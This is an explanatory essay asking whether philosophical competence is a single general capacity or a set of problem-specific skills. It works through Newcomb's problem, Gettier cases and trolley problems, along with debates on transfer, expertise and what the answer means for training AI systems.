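# Is Philosophical Competence One General Ability or Many Separate Skills?

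## What the question asks

Philosophical competence is how good a person or system is at solving philosophical problems, which is different from knowing what philosophers have said. A student may recite every published reply to a puzzle and still have nothing useful to say when a teacher changes one detail. Someone who has read no philosophy may see at once how the change affects the puzzle.

Philosophers work on problems as different as the nature of knowledge, free will, rational choice and the wrongness of killing. Nobody has settled whether people who are good at one of these tend to be good at the others. One view is that philosophers rely heavily on a single general capacity in every field. Another is that they rely on many problem-specific skills, each of which helps with one kind of problem and little with the rest. On a third, deflationary view, philosophers have no special ability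 and use the same reasoning that people use everywhere else.

### Three problems

Newcomb's problem belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would take that box alone.

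The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two respectable principles conflict here. By the principle of dominance, an agent should prefer an option that does better in every possible state of the world. Both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one whatever the predictor has done, so on this principle the agent should take both. The other principle is to weight each outcome by its probability given the choice, which favours taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, as in the calculation in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, and two boxes are worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. By this method, any accuracy above 50.05% favours taking one box.

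A good answer to Newcomb's problem must pick a side and answer the objections to it. Someone who takes both boxes must explain why dominance is a sound principle here when it plainly fails elsewhere. In the encyclopedia's example of failure, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. Taking the second box does not change what is in the first, so the two-boxer can say that dominance applies only when the choice has no causal influence on the outcome, but must then explain why people who take one box end up richer. (The usual reply is that the problem rewards irrationality.) The one-boxer must deal with a different case, in which a hidden condition causes both an illness and a pleasant habit. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve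 it. The one-boxer must explain why good news is a reason to act in Newcomb's case and not in this one, or accept that it is a reason in both.

One common definition of knowledge was that a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. Gettier (1963) gave two counterexamples in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he does not seem to know it, because it is true by luck.

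A good answer here has to add a condition for knowledge that rules out Smith's belief without also ruling out most of what people ordinarily know. One option is to require that the belief not rest on a false one, as Smith's rests on the belief that Jones will get the job. A critic will then look for a belief that meets this condition but still isn't knowledge. For example, someone might read the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, perhaps without ever having formed a belief about whether the clock works. Another option is to reject one of Gettier's assumptions. He assumed that a person can have good reason to believe something false, and that good reason carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. A philosopher who denies either can resist the counterexample, but denying the first leaves people with good reason to believe very little,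 and denying the second means that careful deduction no longer extends what they may reasonably believe.

The trolley problem comes from ethics. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. In the second, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of framing anybody. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would injure one person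 in order to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then changed a detail. The driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing next to the switch. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody and only lets five people die, so by Foot's reasoning he ought to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought that he may throw it. She then considered whether this case differs from that of a surgeon who cuts up one healthy man to supply organs to five patients because the surgeon needs his victim. The surgeon could not save his patients if the man vanished, while the bystander could save his five with nobody on the side track. But if the side track bends round to rejoin the main one, and the man on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley, the bystander needs him too. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. In another well-known version, the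 only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge, and most people who would pull the lever think it wrong to push, according to the New Statesman (2025). An answer has to identify the feature that explains all these verdicts, or give a reason for abandoning some of them, and it has to hold up in new cases.

These problems are difficult in different ways. Thomson reported that everyone she had asked said the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. Gettier likewise treated it as clear that Smith does not know. In both problems, the verdicts come easily but the principle behind them is hard to find. With Newcomb's problem, people disagree about the verdict itself. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick as saying that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. When Martin Gardner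 put the problem to readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, their letters favoured one box by 5 to 2. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

The problems still follow a similar pattern. Someone states a principle, someone else constructs an apparent counterexample, and the first person either amends the principle or accepts the unwelcome consequence. This similarity alone does not show whether people who do this well with Newcomb's problem also do it well with trolley problems.

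### Competence without an answer key

A teacher can measure a pupil's skill at long division by counting correct answers, because mathematics, like programming, is a verifiable domain, a field in which someone can check answers reliably. The three problems above are what Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call conceptual questions. Such questions have no true answer that anyone can realistically access and check against, and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but people can still make progress on them by considering and debating arguments. This possibility of progress separates them from matters of taste. According to the essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of repairs, but a philosophical dispute may remain unsettled after any number of rounds.

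Many problems have some parts that can be checked and others that can't. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting systems, where mathematics can settle whether a set of requirements on a voting rule is consistent, but whether those requirements capture what anybody means by fairness is a conceptual question. Similarly, anyone can check the expected values in Newcomb's problem, but nobody can look up whether a rational agent should calculate them from those probabilities. Mistakes in the checkable parts, such as getting the arithmetic wrong or failing to see that Smith's conclusion does follow from his evidence, are useful to an examiner as evidence of a person's competence. But checking these parts mostly identifies bad work, since two people can get every such step right and still differ greatly in how well they handle the rest.

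Marking people on their conclusions would not work either. Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer, so an examiner who gave credit for taking both boxes would be measuring agreement with the examiner. People can also reach the same conclusion through reasoning of very different quality. According to Slate, Isaac Asimov, who wrote to Gardner, chose both boxes to assert his free will and to snub the predictor, whom he identified with God. A causal decision theorist would get the same mark for taking both boxes on the ground that the choice cannot affect what is already inside them.

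People who want to assess philosophical work generally judge the arguments. Cooper and colleagues defend this practice by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. Context makes arguments even easier to judge. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the most good overall, is that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. The objection is sensible against a bare statement of the theory but nearly irrelevant against someone who has expressly confined it to finite cases, and a convinced utilitarian and a convinced opponent can agree about that. When Cooper and colleagues rated critiques for their dataset, they found that raters could largely agree on how strong a critique was even when they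 held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

The method works less well for arguments that consist of little more than an invented case and an invitation to react to it, such as Thomson's loop and, in part, Gettier's story about the coins. A judge who does not share the reaction will find the argument weak, and will often have reached the opposite conclusion for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but say it caused them much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant, though they allow that other raters might have had a different experience. There is also a circularity, since judging arguments well takes philosophical competence. A score built on such judgments is only as good as the judges, and it will not reveal a blind spot they all share.

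### Correlation, mechanism and transfer

Even if there is a reasonable way to score people, the claim that a single capacity lies behind good philosophy could mean any of three things. It could mean that people who are good at one field of philosophy tend to be good at the others (correlation), that people use the same mental process in each field (mechanism), or that learning in one field improves performance in another (transfer). Writers easily confuse these claims because a single capacity would make all three likely, but any of them can be true when the other two are false.

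Two skills can be correlated, share a mechanism, or transfer from one to the other, and each of these can occur without the other two. Across a primary school, children who read well also throw a ball further, because older children do both better. The two skills are correlated, but nobody thinks that they use the same process or that practising reading lengthens a throw. Reading the board and catching a ball share a mechanism, since a child uses the same eyes for both. But if every child in a class sees well, eyesight will not explain differences in either skill, so the two scores may be uncorrelated, and practising catching does not sharpen the eyes for reading. Learning to read can make a child a better cook, because the child can now follow a recipe. This is transfer, even though judging what a soup lacks is nothing like reading, and in a class where everyone can already read, the best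 reader need not be the best cook.

Whether philosophical test scores correlate is likewise a separate question from whether one ability produces them. If people who do well on Newcomb's problem also do well on Gettier cases, the reason might be a common ability, but it might also be more schooling or more patience with odd stories. Statisticians can extract a common factor from a set of test scores, but that factor summarises what the scores share and need not correspond to any single thing in the mind. Conversely, everyone might test principles against cases by the same process and differ only in how much they know about probability or how finely they distinguish moral situations, in which case the process would be general but the scores would not correlate.

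Transfer is improvement on a task that a person was not trained on, caused by training on a different task. It is near if the tasks are alike and far if they are not, but philosophical problems can be alike in structure and differ in subject matter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two isolated players does better by acting uncooperatively whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis saw that if the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike, each faces a Newcomb problem, even though there are no boxes or predictors. This is because one twin's choice is a sign of the other's but does not cause it. If a student learns to handle the boxes and can then handle the twins, the transfer is near in structure but far in subject matter. Transfer from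 the boxes to Smith's coins would be far in both respects, and transfer of that kind would be the strongest evidence for a general capacity.

Which of the three claims matters depends on what someone wants to do. A hospital considering a philosopher for its ethics committee, with only her work on probability to go by, needs to know only whether ability in the two areas is correlated. A department considering a compulsory logic course to improve its students' ethics essays needs to know whether training in logic transfers to ethics. Knowing the mechanism would help in both cases but isn't necessary.

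### Why the answer matters for AI

Developers of AI systems are in the same position as the department. They can train a system on only some problems, and the answer determines how much that training helps with the rest. Verifiable domains are convenient for training because a program can mark the answers, and Cooper and colleagues noted in September 2025 that the so-called reasoning models had made rapid progress on mathematics and coding. They guessed that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions. If far transfer is strong, developers can improve a system's ethics or decision theory by training it on whatever is easiest to mark. If it is weak, they need good examples and good judges for each kind of philosophical problem.

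They would also need a list of the kinds. A reply in the discussion beneath *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* raises the possibility that models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problems without anyone noticing, because nobody knew those classes existed and so nobody tested for them. A general capacity would give a system some protection against this, since what it learned on familiar problems would help with unfamiliar ones. If the system had only separate skills, it would lack that protection, and its good results on problems about boxes, coins and trolleys would not warn its developers.

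## The case for one general capacity

Problems about boxes, coins and trolleys differ in subject, but none has an agreed method of solution. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, suggests that philosophy is what people do when they try to answer questions for which they have no established method. On this definition, a question on any subject is philosophical if people lack such a method for answering it. If people have a way of making progress on such questions at all, it might therefore work on any of them.

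### Philosophy as a slow general method

Dai also describes philosophy as a way of handling unfamiliar cases. Machine-learning systems often do badly on inputs unlike their training examples, and in 2019 Dai called their guesses about such inputs essentially random. People can sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused, instead of confidently applying an old rule. His examples include whether it would be worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people, and whether insects deserve moral concern. Everyday experience of weighing harms gives little guidance on either question, but Dai thinks people can potentially use philosophical reasoning to extend their judgments to such cases "in a principled or correct way".

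Noticing that a case is unfamiliar is easier than working out what to think about it. One commenter on the post points out that even a simple statistical reasoner would show something like confusion. If a coin comes up heads a thousand times and then tails, the reasoner becomes less sure about the coin and has reason to investigate before betting again. But the reasoner already has a list of hypotheses about coins, while someone wondering about insects has no such list. A general capacity for philosophy would therefore be needed mostly after the confusion sets in.

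Dai then tentatively makes his boldest claim, that philosophy "may even be a fully general purpose problem solving technique". His only support is that people don't seem to have a reason to think otherwise, which shifts the burden of proof without supplying evidence. People have worked on some of these problems for thousands of years without solving them, which Dai attributes to the method being so slow that one person could spend a lifetime on a problem and still have little chance of reaching justified confidence in an answer.

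He compares philosophy to a hypothetical computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its output at any time. The computer counts as having solved a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, even if it never stops running. An observer can never tell whether the current answer is final. Philosophers similarly keep changing their minds as new arguments come in. If the comparison is apt, the lack of settled answers does not show that the method has failed. But a machine that would never reach the right answer could look the same for centuries, so this defence also makes the claim of generality very hard to test.

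Because the method is slow, Dai thinks it is best used to find faster methods for whole classes of problems. Philosophers do this when they work on decision theory instead of individual decisions. A correct decision theory would deal with Newcomb's boxes, the psychological twins and the pleasant habit all at once. One commenter imagines that philosophers, by solving many problems, might discover a few "generators", procedures that produce solutions in one field after another, perhaps by translating each problem into a standard form. Such procedures would be excellent evidence for a general capacity. The commenter expects philosophers to need a lot of progress on individual problems first. Dai puts more weight on the possibility that a class of problems is easier to understand than its members, as when someone programs a good decision theory into a machine without understanding every decision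 it will face.

His model of philosophical reasoning has three parts. A person proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and evaluates existing ones. Everything they have considered also updates a hidden state, which changes how they propose and evaluate from then on. For example, someone who has just read about Smith and the ten coins may think of the stopped-clock case, which would not have occurred to them the day before. They may also start checking every new definition of knowledge for cases of lucky truth, without being able to say exactly what they have learned.

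Dai uses the model to explain why training an AI system to do philosophy may be difficult. Developers might manage to imitate the part that evaluates arguments, and would then be tempted to have a computer search for the arguments that the imitation scored highest. He does not see how anyone could be confident that this would turn out well in the long run. The other two parts are harder to imitate, because there are few examples of people proposing good new arguments and nobody can observe the hidden state.

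The model would fit every field of philosophy, but a shared process does not by itself make competence general. Learning will transfer from one problem to another if thinking about Smith's coins changes the hidden state in a way that also helps with Newcomb's boxes. But the model also allows the hidden state to keep separate records for each subject, in which case learning would not transfer.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai offers his own history as a kind of evidence. His interest in science led him to the philosophy of science, then to probability, decision theory, and finally metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it. It looks to him as if "all roads lead to metaphilosophy". A commenter objects that the concept is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives there by definition, and that there may be no single right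 way to do philosophy. Dai grants that this is "definitely a possibility" and wishes more people would study it. His history is also weak evidence that one ability serves for every stage, because he estimates that each step left behind 90 to 99% of the people interested in the previous one. They may have lacked interest rather than ability, but he does not claim to know.

### Asking and answering

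Another commenter on the 2019 post denies that philosophy is a way of solving problems. They say philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out a manageable part of a big question for some science to work on, but "absolutely suck at finding answers". One example is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It is easy to ask whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but the commenter does not think anyone has given a satisfactory answer.

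Other commenters reply that philosophers propose answers all the time, usually just after finding a flaw in someone else's, but are bad at convincing each other. One of them adds that agreement matters little unless the answer is right, and that philosophers agreed for 2,300 years that knowledge was justified true belief before Gettier thought of his counterexamples. Gettier's paper is a good reply to the objection, since he answered the question in its title. However, his answer was no, and it is easier to refute a theory than to produce one that survives. Another commenter observes that philosophers have many ways to generate hypotheses and few ways to eliminate them, so the number of credible candidates tends to grow.

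When people find a reliable way to check the answers to a philosophical question, they generally stop calling it philosophy, as they did with physics. The questions philosophers still work on are therefore mostly unanswered, which explains some of philosophy's reputation for leaving questions unanswered. It is less clear that philosophers deserve credit for the answers that have been found, since scientists found many of them by experiment.

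Even if the objection is right, it does not rule out a general capacity. Someone who could divide a large, vague question in any field into parts that other people can work on would have a very general ability, though a more modest one than Dai has in mind.

### One algorithm for every field

Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats this kind of dividing as the core of philosophical reasoning. The essay, which AI Impacts published, won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Ruthenis describes an algorithm that takes a domain of reality, such as chemical processes or human minds, and looks for a set of concepts that splits it into parts people can study separately. The set should be much smaller than a full description of the domain, allow accurate predictions, and apply to nearly everything in the domain.

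The chemical theory of phlogiston fails these tests. Phlogiston was a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Some materials weigh less after burning, but metals weigh more, so chemists had to give phlogiston a positive weight in the first case and a negative one in the second. They kept adjusting the concept to fit experiments they had already done, and it rarely predicted the result of a new one.

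Ruthenis takes a formal version of the idea from the work of John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a domain, and let H be a proposed summary of them. H is a good summary if, for each fact Lᵢ,

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other facts) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

Once someone knows the summary, they learn almost nothing more about one part by studying another. For example, someone who sees one part of a spinning gear moving can work out a lot about how the rest is moving. If they already know how fast the gear is turning, seeing that part adds very little.

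On this account, philosophical reasoning means finding H, and applying an H one already has does not qualify, however much intelligence it takes. An engineer working out how a reactor fault would affect energy policy may need to think very hard but does not need new concepts. Ruthenis suspects that people find H by trying out possible divisions on a large stock of examples and discarding the bad ones, using shortcuts that nobody has yet identified. Physicists and founders of new kinds of business do this too, but philosophers do it for the world as a whole.

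In ethics, the examples are people's feelings about particular acts. Someone who feels that stealing is bad may not know why, but can imagine a theft that nobody would ever discover and see whether the feeling remains. The trolley problem allows a fuller test of the algorithm. The facts to summarise are the verdicts that Foot, Thomson and others reported, and the summary is whatever feature of the cases predicts those verdicts. Three simple principles do increasingly well:

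| Case | Verdict | Save the greater number | Don't injure one person to help others | Don't use a plan that needs the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers towards one man | Permitted | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Judge frames an innocent man | Forbidden | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Bystander throws the switch | Permitted | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Surgeon takes one man's organs | Forbidden | Fails | Fits | Fits |
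| Bystander throws the switch, looped track | Permitted | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| Someone pushes a man off a footbridge | Forbidden | Fails | Fits | Fits |

Of the six verdicts, saving the greater number gets three right, Foot's distinction gets four, and the principle about needing the victim gets five. A philosopher could get all six by adding an exception for looped tracks, but this would repeat the chemists' mistake, because the exception would come from the case it was supposed to explain. Under the algorithm, the philosopher would instead look for a different feature and then test it on cases not used in the search. If the feature was the right one, the remaining details, such as whether the vehicle was a tram or a trolley, would not change the verdict.

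The philosopher could also decide that Thomson was wrong about the loop, and the principle about needing the victim would then fit all the remaining cases. Moral philosophers sometimes have good reason to discard a verdict, whereas a chemist cannot discard a measurement just to save a theory. Ruthenis allows for this by saying that an "ought" enters when people decide which feelings to count, and that the process afterwards is the same as in any other field. But moral philosophers spend much of their time arguing about which verdicts to keep. If they need a separate skill for that, the algorithm covers only part of what makes them good at ethics.

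Ruthenis also classes the surgeon's case separately, as a test of wisdom, defined as the ability to predict how well a way of making decisions would work in practice. A wise person would notice that if surgeons regularly did this, people would stop going to hospital. So even in this scheme, a good answer to the trolley problem appears to draw on two abilities.

Whether one algorithm would make somebody good at every field is a separate question. Ruthenis discusses researchers who can find new concepts in their own field but are not broadly competent philosophers, and suggests that they probably could be if they were interested. Someone who believed in separate skills would say that they lacked the ability, and Ruthenis offers no data to show which explanation is right.

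Ruthenis expects every sufficiently general mind to become good at philosophy, because good concepts make thinking take less effort. This is partly true by definition, since Ruthenis counts a system as generally intelligent only if it can discover new concepts wherever they exist, and a system that could not do philosophy would not qualify. Dai had already described an apparent exception in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). He imagined a machine that starts from fixed assumptions about how likely each possible world is, updates those probabilities on evidence, and always picks the action with the best expected result. People might well call it highly intelligent, but he thought it could never realise its starting assumptions were wrong.

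### The argument from evolution

Dai wondered why people are not like this machine. He wrote in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that evolution is "lazy and shortsighted", and it is hard to see how philosophical ability would have helped foragers or early farmers survive. Yet people have made progress. In the field he knew best, they began with no concept of probability, learned to value gambles, developed rules for revising degrees of belief, and eventually found what he took to be faults in those rules. Dai suggested three possible explanations but did not know how to choose between them. Nearly all possible minds might have philosophical ability, evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else, or humans might have been lucky.

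Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog while a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) that human philosophical ability evolved as a side effect. People know the answers to some philosophical questions, but evolution did not select them for this, since being right about Newcomb's problem did not help their ancestors reproduce. He concludes that evolution must have selected for "a broader faculty of reason" that also works on philosophy. If he is right, developers who build very intelligent systems may get philosophical competence without specifically aiming at it.

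The premise that people have philosophical knowledge is more secure for some examples than for others. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erase her memory of any earlier waking, and ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one third, but he accepts that others disagree and invites them to substitute their own example. It is easier to agree with him that average utilitarianism, the theory that people should make average well-being as high as possible, is false. One reason is that it would favour creating miserable people as long as everyone else was even more miserable. But this is a refutation, like Gettier's, and people may be much better at finding mistakes in theories than at finding the true theory.

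Bentham's Bulldog also considers the possibility that people's own attitudes make moral claims true, in which case their moral knowledge would need no special explanation. He replies that attitudes cannot settle whether God exists or which theory of time is correct. This is reasonable, but philosophers disagree deeply about both questions, so neither is a good example of something humans have found out.

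The second premise, that evolution did not select for philosophy, is plausible if it means that our ancestors gained nothing from answering Newcomb's problem correctly. But evolution could still have selected for many of the things philosophers do. Our ancestors had to judge who was to blame for an injury, predict what people like themselves would do, and notice when someone's story did not add up. Each of these would be useful in some part of philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog says that evolution made humans smart and also gave them "a bunch of intuitions", and those intuitions might be separate skills.

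The main difficulty with inferring a broader faculty is that philosophers could be combining old abilities that evolved for other purposes. Drivers do this when they use eyesight, a sense of speed and coordination between hands and feet. Humans did not evolve to drive cars, but nobody concludes that they have a general faculty of transport. Someone who believes in a general capacity can reply that driving is one task, whereas philosophers deal with many kinds of problems that no forager ever met. The more varied the problems, the less likely it is that humans happen to have a suitable old ability for each one. This reply has some force, but it depends on people being reasonably good at the whole range of problems, not just the few that suit their old abilities. It is also harder than it may seem to rule out that humans have the right abilities by luck, because only creatures that can do philosophy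 can wonder why they can.

Even if humans have a general faculty of reason, Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it is enough to find the truth. Careful reasoning may only make people's beliefs more consistent, so those who start with mistaken beliefs end up consistent but still mistaken. For instance, someone convinced that animal pain does not matter can build a coherent ethics around that belief. He raises the possibility that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian would be equally good philosophers and never agree.

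Against this, he argues that people know things they could not have learned from consistency alone. The idea that the universe came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories, is consistent, but people know it is false. This example shows that humans have some good starting points, but not that they have equally good ones in ethics or that the ones they have came from the same faculty. A person might reason equally well about everything and still be a poor moral philosopher because of the intuitions they started with.

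Some starting points may also require particular experiences. Bentham's Bulldog considers whether a system that cannot feel pain could see that pain is bad, and whether understanding consciousness requires being conscious. He expects systems trained on human writing to pick up many human intuitions, and adds that if consciousness is necessary, people should build conscious systems to do the philosophy. If he is right to worry, though, the philosophy of mind and parts of ethics require experiences that decision theory does not, and reasoning ability alone would not make up for lacking them.

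He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This estimate covers every method, including training systems directly on philosophy. He says it isn't obvious whether a system with superhuman general intelligence would be superhuman at philosophy as a result, and that he "could see things going either way".

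## The case for many separate skills

The opposing view is that philosophers rely on a collection of problem-specific skills. Most of the people whose arguments support it were asking whether schools can teach critical thinking or how people become experts in fields such as medicine. Applying their conclusions to philosophy as a whole is therefore an inference, and it is safer in some cases than in others.

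### Thinking about something

In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), the philosopher of education John McPeck rejected the idea of a general critical-thinking skill. He argued that "thinking is always thinking about X", and that X must be something in particular. He concluded that the phrase "critical thinking" names no skill until someone says what the thinking is about, and that a critical-thinking course without a particular subject has no content.

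McPeck is right that thinking is always about something in particular, but that isn't enough to show that reasoning skills are specific to each subject. Reading is always reading some particular text, yet someone who can read one newspaper can usually read another. McPeck needs a further reason to think that reasoning transfers less easily than reading.

McPeck, in *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, compares a general reasoning ability to being "generally speedy". People can be fast at running, typing or changing mufflers, but nobody credits them with a single skill called speed, because there are too many ways of being fast. McPeck thinks the idea of such a skill is incoherent. This seems too strong, because someone could time a hundred people at all three tasks, and if the same people always came first, "generally speedy" would describe them well.

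McPeck's distinction between achievements and abilities is more useful. Reaching the summit of a mountain is an achievement, but it doesn't show which abilities a man used, since he may have gone by helicopter. McPeck thinks that test designers forget this when they list abilities such as recognising unstated assumptions. The makers of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a widely used test, say that it measures five abilities. McPeck traces these to a list in a government document and finds no better reason for believing in them than that they appeared to be related to critical thinking. Philosophers could make the same mistake about their own abilities. Gettier found a counterexample to a definition of knowledge and Thomson found one to Foot's principle, but they may have used different abilities to do it.

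Robert Ennis, the main author of a rival set of tests, replied that McPeck had offered no empirical evidence and that the issue was now empirical. McPeck answered that it could not be purely empirical, because the two of them meant different things by critical thinking. Ennis meant the correct assessment of statements, which a standard test could measure. McPeck meant engaging in an activity with reflective scepticism, and there are almost as many ways of doing that as there are activities. He compared the dispute to one between a Freudian and a behaviourist, who could not agree on a test of a cure because the Freudian considers a patient cured when the neurosis no longer troubles him, while the behaviourist waits for the behaviour to stop.

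McPeck is right that a test based on Ennis's definition would not settle the question fairly. But he relies on psychologists' findings himself. He quotes J. P. Guilford, who concluded that problems are "simply too varied" to have a common psychological core, and Jonathan Evans, who reviewed research on deduction and found that people's reasoning depended heavily on its content. If he can cite such findings as support, he must accept that contrary findings could count against his view. He also makes a large exception for IQ.

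In 1989, Ennis separated three claims that people had been calling subject specificity. Roughly, the first is about how people learn, the second is about how standards of evidence differ between fields, and the third is about what "thinking" means. McPeck's argument that thinking is always thinking about some X belongs to the third. Ennis found valuable insights in the first two claims, but complained that the notions of a domain, a field and a subject were too vague. McPeck welcomed the clarification in his reply, *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1990). Ennis recommended teaching critical thinking both in a separate course and within other subjects.

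The University of Idaho's *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction* also defends separate courses in critical thinking, comparing them to a golf practice tee. A golfer who learns to swing there will have to adjust to sand and slopes later, but the swing will not depend on the features of one golf course. Similarly, students who have learned to reason only about economics may be at a loss when a mechanic argues for an expensive repair. The comparison works only if some basic skill of thinking stays the same across subjects, as a swing does across golf courses, and McPeck denied that any does.

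McPeck treated philosophy as a single discipline, and wrote that to do philosophy simply is to engage in critical thought. Neither he nor his opponents were trying to divide it up. Anyone who claims that ethics and decision theory need separate skills is therefore extending his argument to divisions within philosophy that he did not make.

### Knowing when a rule applies

Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, concedes more to Ennis's side. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), he accepts that some principles of reasoning hold in every field. It is always a mistake, for instance, to argue that because burglars carry torches, a man carrying a torch must be a burglar. But people who have learned a principle often don't notice when it applies. They readily understand that twenty throws are better evidence about a loaded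 die than two, yet they conclude that a student is bad at maths after poor marks on two tests. In one experiment, people who had just read a story that closely paralleled a medical puzzle could not solve the puzzle until someone hinted that the story might help.

Even people who see that a principle applies may lack the knowledge to use it. For example, an experimenter should compare groups that are alike in every relevant respect. If she is studying how people learn, she has to know which characteristics affect learning, and she cannot learn that from the principle.

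Newcomb's problem fits Willingham's argument well, though he is not writing about philosophical problems. The student who thinks studying is wasted effort understands the principle of dominance but fails to see that it doesn't apply to him. People can use the principle safely in Newcomb's problem only if they can distinguish a choice that causes the million to be in the box from one that is only a sign that it is there. A person could be very good at this and no better than anyone else at deciding whether a surgeon may take one man's organs.

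The argument is also harder to apply to philosophy because an experimenter needs facts that take years to learn, whereas Newcomb's problem comes with nearly all the facts anyone needs. And someone who believes in a general capacity could accept everything Willingham says and conclude that philosophers have one ability and varying amounts of knowledge.

A defender of separate skills can reply that the relevant knowledge is mostly an ability to recognise patterns. Willingham notes that an expert chess player sees a king, a castle and three pawns in a corner as a single defensive unit. A decision theorist may see at once that the psychological twins are in the same situation as the person choosing between boxes. If people can recognise only the patterns they have practised on, this sort of knowledge differs little from a problem-specific skill. Willingham thinks that existing data favour specific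 skills, but that good critical thinkers might instead have a few general skills that nobody has yet identified.

### Where expertise grows

Expertise is often narrow. Willingham reports that neurologists do not diagnose heart cases well, although experts working just outside their own area still do better than novices. In *Intuition Fail*, Buckwalter (2016) lists being limited to a domain among the ways genuine experts regularly fail.

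Some fields also produce experts more readily than others. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that people acquire expertise from experience only if it provides immediate and accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. As *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* points out, predictability is a property of the environment, so a learner cannot create it through talent or hard work.

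Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, used research on expertise to question whether philosophers are experts at judging imaginary cases. They name weather forecasting, livestock judging and chess as fields that routinely produce experts. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, but a philosopher who judges that Smith's true belief about the ten coins in Gettier's example is not knowledge finds out only whether other people agree. Buckwalter adds that a doctor can compare her reading of an X-ray with other evidence, but philosophers may have only other intuitions to check theirs against.

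Weinberg and colleagues considered three things that philosophical expertise might consist of: better-organised concepts, mastery of established theories, and know-how in dealing with hypothetical cases. They found no good reason in any of these to think that philosophers avoid the mistakes experimenters had found in undergraduates.

This argument concerns verdicts on cases, so it leaves room for philosophers to have special skills in other parts of their work, where they get better feedback. A colleague can prove that someone has miscalculated the value of taking one box, but nobody can prove that someone has drawn the wrong moral distinction between the surgeon and the bystander. Philosophers should therefore be better at the checkable steps than at the others, and better in fields that have more of them. This is an inference from the argument, and it assumes that colleagues' objections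 are poor feedback, which some philosophers dispute. Objections arrive quickly and often show that a principle has a consequence its author never noticed, though they are less useful against errors that the colleagues share.

Uneven ability of this kind would fit the view that philosophers have separate skills, but would not prove it, because people with one general capacity might also practise unevenly. Nado (2014), in *Philosophical Expertise*, thinks that the evidence does not yet defeat the default assumption that philosophers are experts, but that because of it, those who compare philosophers with other experts need to say more specifically what philosophers' expertise is.

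### Expertise of several kinds

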